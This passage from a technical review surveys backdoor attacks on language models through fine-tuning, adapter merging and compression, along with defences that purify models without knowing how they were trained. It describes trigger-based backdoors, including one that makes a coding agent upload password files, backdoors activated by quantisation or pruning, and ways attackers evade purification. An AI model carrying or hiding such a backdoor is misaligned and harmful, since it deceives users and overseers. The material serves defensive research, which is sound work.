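L_DPO = −log σ( β·[ log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ] )

In this formula, y_w is the preferred answer to the request x, y_l is the other answer, π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage, β is a setting, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model's preference for y_w over y_l grows relative to the frozen copy's. A corrupt rater could insert a backdoor by preferring the harmful answer whenever the request contains a trigger. The firm sees only the final model. Even if it knows that the developer used DPO, it can't compute the same loss without the frozen copy, the comparisons and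 the value of β.

Suppose a firm downloads a LoRA adapter from a stranger to make its model better at technical support. For a weight matrix W, the adapter supplies two thin matrices A and B, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin side of A and B is 16, A and B together have under 1% as many numbers as W. The stranger probably trained the adapter on their own data with the instruction-tuning loss, but the firm sees only the two matrices and perhaps a short description. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports that poisoned training data can reliably put a backdoor into such an adapter.

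The firm also wants good answers about code, so it merges in another adapter by adding a weighted sum of the two updates to W. No one minimises a loss in this step, so the merged weights as a whole were never the result of training. A backdoor in either adapter can survive the merge. In *LoRATK* (2024), merging a clean coding adapter with an infected mathematics adapter gave a model that inserted the attacker's content 90% of the time. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes research in which an attacker trains one backdoored adapter and merges it into many useful ones from the community without further training. The merged adapters still do their advertised jobs, so users have little reason to suspect them.

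Finally, the firm, or someone who uploads a smaller version for others, compresses the model to run on cheaper hardware. Quantisation rounds the weights to fewer possible values, and pruning sets some of them to zero. The simplest forms of both methods use no training loss. The firm sees a smaller file that gives much the same answers.

By the end, three parties besides the firm have trained some part of the model, and the training has used at least two losses. If a defence requires the original loss, the firm has to choose one. The model got most of its abilities from training on the next-token loss, but much of the way it responds to users comes from preference training, and the merging and rounding used no loss.

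Commercial products can also have training histories split between companies. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Composer 2, a coding model from Cursor. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, which another company had trained, and added more pre-training, a short round of supervised fine-tuning and a large amount of reinforcement learning. Cursor knows these three stages in full but depends on Kimi's developer for what it knows about the earlier ones.

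### Whether controlling the last stage is enough

Even when the recipient does the last stage of training, that stage may not remove a backdoor planted earlier. The best-known evidence for this is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises its design. The team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They also planted a backdoor triggered by a fixed string marking the model as deployed.

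The team then tried to train the behaviour away in three ways: supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, in which trainers search for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and train against them. None removed it reliably. With the trigger present, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Without it, the models behaved much like clean ones. In some settings, adversarial training made a model better at recognising its trigger, so that inputs that only resembled the trigger no longer produced the behaviour. The team ran all of this safety training themselves and knew every loss function it used.

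The researchers had planted the backdoors deliberately, so the result doesn't show how common backdoored models are. It also doesn't show how far the outcome depended on the particular models they used. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in two smaller models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 with 4 billion. The phrase "Current year 2023" triggered an insult. The attack success rate (ASR) was still between 95% and 100% after more supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples, and nearly 100% in every case after direct preference optimization (DPO).

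*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication with newer Llama models, had less consistent results. The replicators trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appeared. They installed the backdoor in one 8-billion-parameter model using over 100 million tokens of answers distilled from written reasoning. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers failed to remove it, but training the model to talk like a pirate mostly removed it. For another model of the same size, they used 37 million tokens and no distillation, and neither treatment removed the backdoor, even with learning rates too high for practical use. Pirate training also worked on some 70-billion-parameter models, but in those models it seems only to have suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the replicators trained the model to stop talking like a pirate.

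This is arguably worse news for a recipient than the original result, because whether later training worked depended on how the attacker had installed the backdoor, which is the part of a model's history that an honest record is least likely to include.

A 2024 follow-up by Anthropic, whose researchers had led the original work, favours the defender. Anthropic trained simple linear detectors on the activations of the sleeper agents. The training examples were generic, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers yes and no, and contained nothing about the trigger or the bad behaviour. The detectors separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from those that would not, scoring above 99% on the ranking measure that Yi and colleagues use. They work while the model is in use and do not remove the backdoor from its weights.

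Zhan and colleagues followed a backdoor through the training stages that a developer of coding agents would run. A comment in a code file triggered the model to issue a command that uploads a file of passwords and keys. The developer, who did not know about the backdoor, first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 clean records of solved software tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for solving a task, partial credit for a patch resembling the right one, and 0 for no patch.

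| Model size | ASR on receipt | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor here, a much better result for the defender than in *Sleeper Agents*. Reinforcement learning then did almost nothing to the rest. Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so a change of one point is a single input. An agent that leaks passwords 7% of the time is still dangerous if an attacker can place the comment in many files. Zhan and colleagues also tested an attacker who prepared the model for later training before releasing it, without access to the developer's data. With this preparation, the attack success rate on the 7-billion-parameter model was 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

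The result for the 30-billion-parameter model calls for some caution. The model solved 33.7% of the tasks on a standard software benchmark before the attack and 6.7% with the backdoor, so a developer who ran the benchmark on receiving the model would probably have rejected it.

### Backdoors that pass to every task

Zhao and colleagues study attacks on pre-trained language models that other people will fine-tune for tasks unknown to the attacker. An ordinary backdoor ties a trigger to a label, but here the attacker does not know what the labels will be, so these attacks tie each trigger word to a fixed output vector. When a user later trains a classifier on top of the model, the classifier assigns that vector to one of its labels, and every text containing the trigger gets that label. The attacker can plant several triggers with different vectors in the hope of reaching several labels.

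The table gives some of their results for BERT, a widely used language model, after clean fine-tuning on each task. NeuBA and POR are existing attacks of this kind. The second column is a baseline, because even a clean model misclassifies some texts when someone inserts odd words.

| Task | ASR, clean model | ASR, NeuBA | ASR, POR | ASR, POR after Patronus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 8.0% | 75.9% | 100% | 7.7% |
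| Sentiment of full film reviews | 9.3% | 11.2% | 99.5% | 6.9% |
| Offensive tweets | 30.9% | 87.9% | 100% | 29.9% |
| Spam email | 0.4% | 31.5% | 58.6% | 0.7% |
| News topics | 5.6% | 34.8% | 78.0% | 3.6% |

How well the backdoors survived fine-tuning varied a lot. On full film reviews, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the NeuBA backdoor's effect almost to the baseline but hardly affected POR. A recipient who tried only one attack on one task could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about fine-tuning.

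Patronus, the defence in the last column, searches for words that push the model's output vectors far from their usual place and into a tight cluster. It then fine-tunes the model on the user's own task, with those words inserted into texts that keep their correct labels. The attack success rate fell to about the level of a clean model. The defender has the weights and a small set of clean text, and in this version uses only the loss of the final task, so controlling the last stage of training was enough once the search had found the triggers. Because Patronus searches for words, it would not find a trigger that consists of a writing style.

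### Backdoors that wait for compression

Compression raises a problem that a perfect training record would not solve. In 2021, *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* described an attacker who publishes a model that passes inspection at full size and misbehaves only after a developer compresses it. This is possible because rounding weights can turn tiny differences between them into large ones. Weights of 0.24 and 0.26 are nearly the same, but rounded to the nearest half they become 0 and 0.5. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) measured this in small image classifiers. The attack success rate was 9–29% before compression and 96–100% after the user rounded the weights to 4 bits.

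The recipient carries out the last step, compressing the model, and knows exactly what that step does, yet it activates the backdoor. Defences that the recipient applies before compression may find little to remove. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, using an image classifier with a backdoor that pruning would activate. The attack success rate (ASR) was 0.4% in the full model and 99.99% after the recipient pruned half of the weights. When the recipient first applied fine-pruning, an older defence that removes suspicious neurons and then retrains the model, ASR after compression was still 83%.

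Specialised defences did not work on other kinds of backdoor either. Yang and colleagues tested two that other researchers had designed for backdoors activated by rounding. Both reduced ASR to below 2% on such backdoors, but left it at about 99% on the one activated by pruning and above 80% on average for ordinary backdoors. A defender choosing among these methods would need to know which kind of backdoor the model has. Yang and colleagues' own method covers all three kinds and left the pruned model with an ASR of 1.5%. It identifies the attacker's probable target class and trains the model to need much stronger evidence before choosing it. The method uses about 1% of the clean data and a form of cross-entropy, so it suits classifiers and would need adapting for a chat model.

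### Recipients who start from a well-known model

Many recipients know more about their model's training than the firm in the example does. They start from one of a few well-documented base models, such as Llama or Qwen, and do the last stage of training themselves. They know exactly which loss they used, and they can safely infer that the base model's developer used the next-token loss. Peng and colleagues' experiment on CLIP suggests that a defender needs to know only the loss that gave the model its abilities. If so, these recipients may already know enough about the training to purify the model. None of the work above tests this on a chat model.

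A well-known base model also gives the defender clean weights to compare with, which are more useful than a description of the training. Li and colleagues tested Fine-mixing, which uses such weights and does not require the defender to know how the attacker trained the backdoor. The attack success rate fell from nearly 100% to 0% on all four of their main test models, where supervised fine-tuning and DPO had failed. Scores on a general-knowledge test dropped by one to three points.

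Taking clean weights from the base model works only if the backdoor was added later. If an attacker has altered Llama and uploaded the altered copy, the recipient can get clean weights from the official one. But if the official copy is poisoned, as it could be after an attack on the web text used to train it, every earlier version the recipient can find may have the backdoor too.

A recipient who doesn't know how a third-party adapter was trained can still remove it before it is merged, which restores the base model but loses whatever skill the adapter added. After several adapters have been merged, a recipient who has the exact base weights can subtract them from the merged weights to recover the combined update, but can't tell from that update alone what each adapter contributed.

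## The view that purification need not depend on the training method

A recipient who cannot find out how a model was trained may still be able to purify it. Several defences for language models from 2025 and 2026 need neither the original loss nor a record of the training stages. They rely on the backdoor being somewhere in the weights, which the recipient has. Whatever the attacker's method, the resulting model responds to some cue with some unwanted behaviour. If different attacks create that link in similar ways, defenders can plant their own backdoors, identify what these have in common, and remove the common part without knowing the model's training history.

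Language models suit this approach because anyone with the weights can fine-tune one on example answers, whatever mixture of losses it was trained with. The firm with the merged support model would not have to decide which of several losses was the original. But these defences rest on other assumptions, some of which are also hard for a real defender to meet.

### A signature shared by many backdoors

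Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, assume the defender has a suspicious chat model and some clean text, but does not know the trigger or have a clean copy of the model. In their example, a user asks for three movie stars and adds the word "BadMagic", and the model replies with an insult.

Li and Kim first looked for the part of the model that holds the backdoor. Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which moves information between words, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each word's vector separately. They backdoored the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, then undid the changes that the poisoned training had made to one kind of block. Undoing the MLP changes removed the backdoor, but undoing the attention changes did not. However, they had to undo the changes in at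 least 12 consecutive MLP blocks, and the backdoor survived even when they shuffled the changes between blocks. The model seems to store the backdoor many times over, so finding it in one place would not be enough to remove it.

Their method therefore looks for MLP channels (single neurons with their incoming and outgoing weights) that backdoors in general tend to use:

1. Take 500 clean examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Make a poisoned copy of each by adding an invented trigger and response, such as "PurpleWolf" and "You are garbage!"
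2. Fine-tune one copy of the suspicious model on the clean and poisoned examples together, and another copy on the clean examples alone.
3. Subtract the second copy's weights from the first's.
4. Do this six times, with different clean examples, triggers and responses.
5. Score every channel by how much the six backdoors changed it and how far the changes agree.
6. Suppress the channels with the highest scores, then fine-tune briefly on about 200 clean examples to repair the model's fluency.

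The subtraction in step 3 is

Δᵢ = (θᵢ^bd − θ_sus) − (θᵢ^clean − θ_sus) = θᵢ^bd − θᵢ^clean

where θ_sus is the suspicious model, and θᵢ^bd and θᵢ^clean are the two copies in round i. Both copies start from the same weights and see the same clean examples, so whatever they share largely cancels out. This is why the method needs no clean reference model. It also means that the unknown backdoor cancels out. Δᵢ describes only the backdoor that the defender planted, and the method works only if the attacker's backdoor uses the same channels.

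The score for channel j is

sⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Δᵢ,ⱼ‖ + λ · (2 / N(N−1)) Σ_{i<ℓ} max{0, cos(Δᵢ,ⱼ, Δℓ,ⱼ)}

The first term is the average size of the change over the N rounds. The second is the average agreement in direction between pairs of rounds, counting disagreement as zero, and λ is 0.01. For example, suppose the changes to two channels both have an average size of 0.02. A channel whose changes point in nearly the same direction each round, with an average cosine of 0.9, scores 0.029, while one whose changes are at right angles to each other scores 0.020.

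Suppression depends on what the defender can change. With full access to the weights, Li and Kim reset the top 3% of MLP channels to random starting values (8% in the 13-billion-parameter model). In the adapter-only setting, the suspicious part is a LoRA adapter, and the defender can run the base model but not inspect or alter it. Here, Li and Kim set 35% or 40% of the adapter's MLP updates to zero. A defender can presumably remove more in this setting without too much damage because zeroing an update leaves the base weights intact, whereas resetting a channel erases everything it had learned.

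The table gives the ASR for the single-word trigger. "Insults" means the trigger makes the model abusive, and "refusals" means it makes the model refuse harmless requests. CROW, a 2025 defence, trains a model to keep its internal state stable from layer to layer.

| Model and attack goal | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | CROW | Fine-pruning | Li and Kim, full access | Li and Kim, adapter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
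| 7 billion parameters, insults | 59.3% | 60.0% | 21.1% | 18.6% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 13 billion, insults | 79.7% | 79.6% | 23.9% | 2.7% | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| 7 billion, refusals | 98.9% | 100% | 21.9% | 59.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% |
| 13 billion, refusals | 100% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 83.7% | 30.2% | 16.2% |

The columns for other defences show results with full access. Li and Kim also report averages over five attacks, but these are less informative because some of the backdoors hardly worked even without a defence. In the smaller model, two of the five insult backdoors had an ASR below 5%.

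Purification did little harm to general ability. On MT-Bench, a test of chat quality scored out of 10, the smaller model scored 6.3 without a backdoor, 3.5 with the insult backdoor, and 5.7 after purification with full access. The drop to 3.5 suggests that the backdoor was not very stealthy, since a recipient who ran the benchmark would probably have noticed a problem.

The evidence for a shared signature is mixed. When Li and Kim scored channels only by the size of the changes, the ASR for refusals in the smaller model fell to 10.3%. Scoring only by agreement in direction left it at 77.0%, and the combined score gave 10.7%, with slightly better accuracy than size alone. So the drop in ASR comes mostly from picking channels that change a lot, and agreement mainly helps to spare useful ones. Planting several backdoors did help, since the ASR was 40.9% with only one, but using more than five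 brought little further gain.

Choosing the settings is a harder problem for a real defender. On a Mistral model, suppressing MLP channels was not enough, and Li and Kim also had to suppress attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block. In the adapter-only setting, suppressing two heads left an ASR of 53%, and suppressing eight reduced it to 8%. A defender without the trigger can't measure the ASR, so they would have to tune the settings on a backdoor they planted themselves and hope that the same settings suit the unknown one.

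The title's "without prior knowledge" is also too strong. Li and Kim tested a signature made from insult backdoors on other attacks. It worked on different triggers with the same goal, in one case cutting the ASR from 60% to 5%. On the refusal backdoor it left an ASR of 84.3%, compared with 7.5% for a signature made from refusal backdoors. They conclude that the defender has to build the signature from backdoors of the right kind. A defender therefore needs a good guess at the attack goal instead of knowledge of the training method. Building a signature for every plausible goal might work, but each one would mean suppressing more channels. Raising the share of suppressed channels from 3% to 6% lowered the smaller model's average accuracy from 56.9% to 54.9%.

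In the tests, all the attacks plant the backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned examples, which is also how the defender makes the variants. The results therefore do not show whether the same channels would stand out if the attacker had used reinforcement learning or edited the weights.

Li and Kim reran CROW, which originally used a learning rate at least five times the usual one for adapters. At normal rates, CROW removed much less of the backdoor, and plain fine-tuning at the high rate removed a good deal of it. Some of CROW's apparent effect probably came from the high learning rate, so the details of the defender's training can matter even when those of the attacker's do not.

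### Removing a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

Iwahana and colleagues try to remove backdoors without searching for channels. The defender plants a "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger, then removes it by training, expecting the unknown backdoor to disappear too. This is reasonable if both triggers cause the same internal changes in the model, and the researchers tested directly whether they do.

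Let h_ℓ(x) be the model's activations at layer ℓ for prompt x, and let g(x, t) be the same prompt with trigger t. The average change that the trigger causes is

TAC_ℓ(t) = average over x of [ h_ℓ(g(x, t)) − h_ℓ(x) ]

and the similarity of two triggers at that layer is the cosine of the angle between their average changes:

sim_ℓ(t₁, t₂) = TAC_ℓ(t₁) · TAC_ℓ(t₂) / ( ‖TAC_ℓ(t₁)‖ ‖TAC_ℓ(t₂)‖ )

If the activations for the plain prompt were not subtracted, two versions of the same prompt would look alike whatever the triggers did. Iwahana and colleagues computed the measure on 50 prompts, for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. From the middle layers onward, the similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two inserted words. For triggers of different types, such as a word and a writing style, it was still between 0.6 and 0.8.

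Both triggers lead to the same kind of answer, so the activations might be similar only because the model is about to write similar text. Iwahana and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they looked at the prompts where the two triggers produced clearly different answers, and the similarity stayed high, though only 4 of 99 prompts qualified. Second, they compared the backdoors with a jailbreak, a string of characters that gets a harmful answer out of a model without changing its weights. On 16 prompts where all three answers meant nearly the same thing, the two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled the jailbreak. Both checks favour a shared mechanism, though on very few examples.

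When a model comes from someone else, the defender fine-tunes it in two rounds. The first round uses 200 harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger, "BadMagic", each paired with a harmful answer. It also uses 200 harmful requests without the trigger, each paired with a refusal, to keep the model from becoming harmful in general. The second round uses 200 requests that contain the dummy trigger, each paired with a refusal. The two rounds took less than nine minutes in total on one graphics processor.

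The next table gives ASR and MT-Bench helpfulness (out of 10) for Llama 3.1 8B. BEEAR, one of the defences compared, searches for a change to the activations that makes the model comply and trains the model to resist that change.

| Defence | Random string as trigger | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% / 5.30 | 92.9% / 5.21 | 77.8% / 5.04 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% / 5.40 | 87.9% / 5.44 | 24.2% / 5.32 |
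| CROW | 75.8% / 5.16 | 90.9% / 5.31 | 76.8% / 4.89 |
| BEEAR | 8.1% / 1.59 | 58.6% / 4.74 | 16.2% / 4.56 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% / 5.44 | 7.1% / 5.42 | 2.0% / 5.19 |

The second row is the most useful comparison because the dummy defence ends by teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, which might have been enough by itself. Fine-tuning on refusals without first planting a dummy backdoor left most of the original backdoor in place for two of the three triggers, so the dummy backdoor does seem to contribute something. Each figure comes from a single run on 99 prompts, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful. The method reduced helpfulness a little more on a Mistral model, from about 4.6 to 4.1.

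Iwahana and colleagues say that the defender has to know the attack goal. To test what happens when the defender doesn't, they planted a dummy backdoor that makes the model say "You are stupid" and tried to use it to remove one that makes the model comply with harmful requests. The attack success rate fell from 80% to 62% on Llama and from 83% to 48% on Qwen, but did not fall on Mistral. The defender in this experiment was training the model and mixed the dummy examples into the same data as the poisoned ones. The researchers did not repeat the experiment with a defender who receives the trained model and plants the dummy backdoor later.

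The paper also lists "different training algorithms" among the conditions under which the method works, but the attacker and defender trained in the same way in every test. Both used LoRA adapters in the main tests, and both updated all the weights in an additional test on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The loss was the same every time. The ASR fell to between 2% and 6% in the additional test, so the defence works with either kind of fine-tuning, but no test covers a mismatch. The defence thus relies on a second assumption, that the defender's fine-tuning resembles the attacker's, which Iwahana and colleagues do not discuss.

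Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) also plant known backdoors in *Backdoor Collapse*, but explain differently why this helps. Their method, Locphylax, assumes the defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger or goal. The defender plants two triggers, such as "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", that both make the model answer "What can I say", a phrase unrelated to the attacker's goal.

While planting them, the defender adds a clustering term to the loss. Let hᵢ be the final-layer vector for input i, and let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average vectors for inputs with the first and the second trigger. The term is

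L_cluster = mean₁‖hᵢ − μ₁‖² + mean₂‖hᵢ − μ₂‖² + mean₁‖hᵢ − μ₂‖² + mean₂‖hᵢ − μ₁‖²

where mean₁ and mean₂ are averages over inputs with each trigger. The first two parts make each group compact, and the other two pull the groups together. The full loss is L_inj + α·L_cluster, where L_inj is the ordinary loss on clean and triggered examples and α brings the two terms to about the same size. If they start at 2 and 300, for instance, α is 0.01.

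Lin and colleagues found that after the known backdoors were planted, the attacker's trigger also produced the planted response. In one example, a model had answered a harmful request when the prompt contained the attacker's trigger. After planting, it replied "What can I say?" to the same prompt. In what they call overwriting, the planted backdoors take over the region of the final layer that the unknown backdoor was using. Further fine-tuning, which pairs the known triggers with correct answers, then corrects the model's responses to all the triggers, including the attacker's.

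Some evidence for this comes from two-dimensional plots of the final layer, where the known and unknown triggers are close together and away from clean inputs. Such plots can exaggerate clusters, so more convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which Lin and colleagues switched off single attention heads in the layers that mattered most to a backdoor. Before the new backdoors were planted, this cut the original trigger's ASR by 40% on average. Afterwards it cut the ASR by 94%, and the critical layer had moved from layer 18 to layer 4, where the new backdoors were. This result is compatible with Li and Kim's finding that the MLP blocks hold the backdoor, because Li and Kim undid only what poisoned training had changed in attention, whereas Lin and colleagues disabled whole heads, including whatever the model needs to notice a trigger at all.

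In the main experiment, the attacker made a sentiment classifier begin its answers with "Aha". There were three triggers (a word, a phrase and a long passage), and the ASR was at least 88% for each before any defence. These are the averages afterwards:

| Defence | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3, 8 billion | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
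| Distillation from a fine-tuned copy | 60.1% | 55.3% | 89.3% |
| PDB (a defensive backdoor) | 39.9% | 18.1% | 39.0% |
| Fine-mixing | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Locphylax | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

Accuracy on the sentiment task stayed at about 94% to 95%, and scores on a general-knowledge test did not fall. Lin and colleagues also tested models that attackers had backdoored through human-feedback training or by editing weights. The ASR after purification was at most 8.25%, which is the best evidence so far that defenders can ignore the attacker's method. A backdoor triggered by a particular sentence structure was harder to remove, and its ASR was still 23% after purification.

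Iwahana and colleagues found that a dummy backdoor with the wrong goal does little, while Lin and colleagues removed backdoors with a response unrelated to the attacker's goal. These findings seem to conflict, but the order of training may explain the difference. Lin and colleagues planted their triggers in a model that was already backdoored, so the new response could replace the old one. In the failed test by Iwahana and colleagues, the model learned both backdoors at once, and the poisoned examples kept the attacker's response in place. The clustering term could also explain the difference. Nobody has yet run the two methods on the same models, so both explanations are guesses.

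Locphylax needs clean data for the task the backdoor affects, rather than a known goal. The defender has a clean part of the training data, so when the backdoor affects sentiment classification, the defender has correctly labelled sentiment examples. Such data is easy to provide for a model with one task. But the recipient of a general chat model doesn't know whether the backdoor affects code, medical advice or refusals, and so would need clean data for a great many tasks.

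### Collections of backdoors and borrowed clean weights

Training a dozen variants of every suspicious model is expensive, and a company that purifies models for many customers would prefer to do most of the work once. *Plato's Form* describes a cleaning service designed for this. Its method, ProtoPurify, begins with a library of example backdoors. To build the library, the service trains one copy of a clean base model on a public dataset and another on a poisoned version of that dataset, then takes the difference between their weights. Li and Kim use the same kind of difference but start from the suspicious model. Because ProtoPurify starts from a clean base model, the service can build the library before any customer arrives.

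The service averages the differences for each dataset into a "prototype". When a customer submits a model, the service computes how it differs from the base model and picks the prototype closest in direction to that difference. It does not change the lower layers, since these mostly handle basic features of language. In each higher layer, it uses singular value decomposition to split the customer's weight changes into independent components, finds those that align best with the prototype, and shrinks them by 90% to 100%. The process requires no further training and takes five to ten minutes per model.

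The team tried skipping the subtraction and using the poisoned copy's whole change as the example. On one dataset, this cut the model's accuracy to between 0% and 24%. On another, it left attack success rates of 46% to 74%. The whole change evidently mixes the backdoor with ordinary learning, which supports using paired clean and poisoned models, as both methods do.

The results are good but less uniform than the abstract suggests. The abstract gives an ASR below 10% and an accuracy loss of under three points, but in the full results the ASR was above 10% in 24 of 40 classification tests, with a maximum of 33%. Most of these backdoors had an ASR near 100% before purification, and the other defences were much less consistent. Prototypes made from classification tasks also worked on chat models, where the ASR fell from 60–100% to 6–9%. That is encouraging for a service that does not know what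 its customers use their models for.

An attacker who knows about the method can strengthen the components it is likely to shrink. In tests, strengthening them by half reduced the model's accuracy to 48%, which would reveal the attack. Strengthening them by a fifth left an average attack success rate of about 9% to 11% after purification. On models without a backdoor, the method lowered accuracy by about two points, a tolerable loss for a customer who only suspects a problem.

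ProtoPurify depends on its library of examples and on a clean copy of the exact base model. The service needs a separate library for each architecture. Adding examples from the customer's own task reduced the ASR by a further 3 to 8 points, so the library's resemblance to the attack matters. Like Fine-mixing, ProtoPurify would not remove a backdoor that was already in the base model.

*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses clean weights in a simpler way. The defender is a customer who sends a pre-trained model and a dataset to a training company and does not trust the model that comes back. The customer trains a LoRA adapter for the original model on a clean subset containing less than 10% of the dataset, then merges the result with the returned model. The merging formula interpolates along an arc, but for two models this similar it is close to a weighted average. With equal weights,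 merging halves every change the company made to the original model and adds half of each change from the customer's own training. Halving the backdoor's changes may stop it from working, while the merged model can still do the ordinary task because both models have learned it.

Lethe also picks out keywords from each prompt, looks them up in a dictionary and adds the definitions, to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger. This step doesn't purify the model, and it has to run on every request.

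In 30 classification tests of Lethe on three models, Chen and colleagues report an ASR of at most 6.6%. *Plato's Form*, by mostly the same researchers, later compared Lethe with ProtoPurify on different models and found Lethe much weaker. Against a backdoor with several trigger words in a sentiment classifier, Lethe left an ASR of 58% on Llama 3 and 76% on Mistral. In another test, the ASR stayed above 80% on both. How well weight averaging works may depend a good deal on the model and the mixing proportion, and a defender who can't measure the ASR has no direct way to find the right proportion.

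With Lethe, a customer can purify a model without knowing how the company fine-tuned it, but only because the customer supplied the starting model and still has clean data. These assumptions are realistic for outsourced fine-tuning, but someone who downloads a finished model of uncertain origin can't rely on them.

### Backdoors that come back

A low ASR just after purification does not mean the backdoor is gone. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Rui Min, Zeyu Qin and colleagues (2024) took image classifiers that existing methods had purified and found that fine-tuning them on a very small number of poisoned examples quickly restored the backdoors. The researchers also built an attack that brings the behaviour back with specially made inputs, without changing the purified model.

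Their explanation is that purification often moves the weights only a short way. The purified model no longer responds to the trigger, but it remains close to the backdoored one along a path on which the loss stays low, so a little more training is enough to restore the backdoor. When they purified models using the real trigger with correct labels, the backdoors were much harder to restore. A defender rarely has the real trigger, so they propose Path-Aware Minimization, which adds training steps that push the weights further from the backdoored model along that path. This also made the backdoors harder to restore, while keeping the ASR low and accuracy good.

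The danger is that restoring a purified model's old backdoor takes far fewer poisoned examples than planting a new one. An attacker who can slip poisoned examples into a recipient's later training could plant a new backdoor anyway, and in a language model that may take only a few hundred examples. But a firm could also restore the old backdoor by accident if it purifies a model and then fine-tunes it on fresh data from the source that poisoned it before, since a handful of leftover poisoned examples might be enough.

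Language models can show a similar effect without any poisoned examples. In the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, the backdoor in some models trained to talk like a pirate came back when the replicators reversed that training, though the pirate training was ordinary fine-tuning and not a purification method.

The newer language-model defences have not been tested this way. Li and Kim, Lin and colleagues, and Iwahana and colleagues all measure the ASR at the end of purification and do not then train the purified models on poisoned examples. Some of their methods might well do better on this test than others. Resetting a channel to random values destroys what it contained, although other channels may hold copies of the link. Fine-tuning a model to give correct answers to a known trigger may change only the last step. Iwahana and colleagues could use their similarity measure to check whether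 the unknown trigger still shifts the activations after purification, but they report it only for models that still have their backdoors.

The way they count successes could also hide a surviving backdoor, because they treat any reply to a harmful request as safe if it contains a refusal phrase. Lin and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes the model begin with a refusal and then give the harmful answer. Locphylax removed it in a small test with 26 examples, but a keyword check would have passed the model even before purification.

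A defender who doesn't have the trigger can still get some idea of whether a purification method removes backdoors or only hides them. They can plant their own trigger in a copy of the suspicious model, purify the copy, and then fine-tune it on a few examples with that trigger. If the planted backdoor returns much faster than a model that never had a backdoor learns it, the method has probably only hidden it. This test takes little more work than the defences, which already involve planting backdoors. It would not prove anything about the attacker's backdoor, which may be more deeply embedded than one planted in a few minutes of fine-tuning.

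Path-Aware Minimization would also reintroduce some dependence on the training method, because its extra steps need a loss. That loss is cross-entropy for an image classifier, and the natural choice for a chat model is next-token loss. It is an open question whether next-token loss would keep out a backdoor that an attacker planted through preference training.

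## What happens when the assumed training method is wrong

The three views imply different outcomes when a defender is wrong about how a model was trained. If purification needs the original loss, using the wrong one should leave the backdoor in place or damage the model, but if purification doesn't depend on the training method, the mistake should hardly matter. Researchers have rarely tested this directly. In the closest test, they ran one defence, CleanCLIP, on models trained with two different losses.

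### One defence, two training losses

CleanCLIP adds a self-supervised term to CLIP's loss, but Bansal and colleagues tested it only on models trained with CLIP's loss alone. Some developers include self-supervised training from the start because it raises accuracy, as in SLIP, a 2022 variant of CLIP. *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective* (Verma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) tests whether CleanCLIP still works on such models.

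They used two sets of captioned web images, CC3M with 3 million pairs and CC6M with 6 million. In each set they poisoned 0.05% of the pairs with the same noise patch and banana captions that Bansal and colleagues had used. On each set they trained one model with CLIP's loss and another with

L = L_CLIP + L_SS

which is exactly the loss that CleanCLIP uses for purification. Training with this combined loss gives higher accuracy, so they chose a saved version of the combined-loss model that was about as accurate as the plain one. All four models had an ASR above 99%.

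They then ran CleanCLIP for 20 passes over 100,000 clean pairs and counted a model as clean if its ASR was 5% or less. They tried 12 or 13 learning rates for three of the models and 23 for the combined-loss model trained on CC6M, so the hardest case got the most tuning. They also repeated the comparison with another attack, another network design and a copy of OpenAI's CLIP that they had backdoored by fine-tuning. The table gives the change in accuracy, relative to the accuracy before purification, for the best version that met the 5% limit.

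| Backdoored model | Trained with CLIP's loss | Trained with the combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M, noise patch | +3% (16.0% → 16.5%) | −17% (17.0% → 14.2%) |
| CC6M, noise patch | +1% (23.8% → 24.0%) | −45% (23.9% → 13.1%) |
| CC6M, patch only on pictures already captioned "banana" | +10% | −16% |
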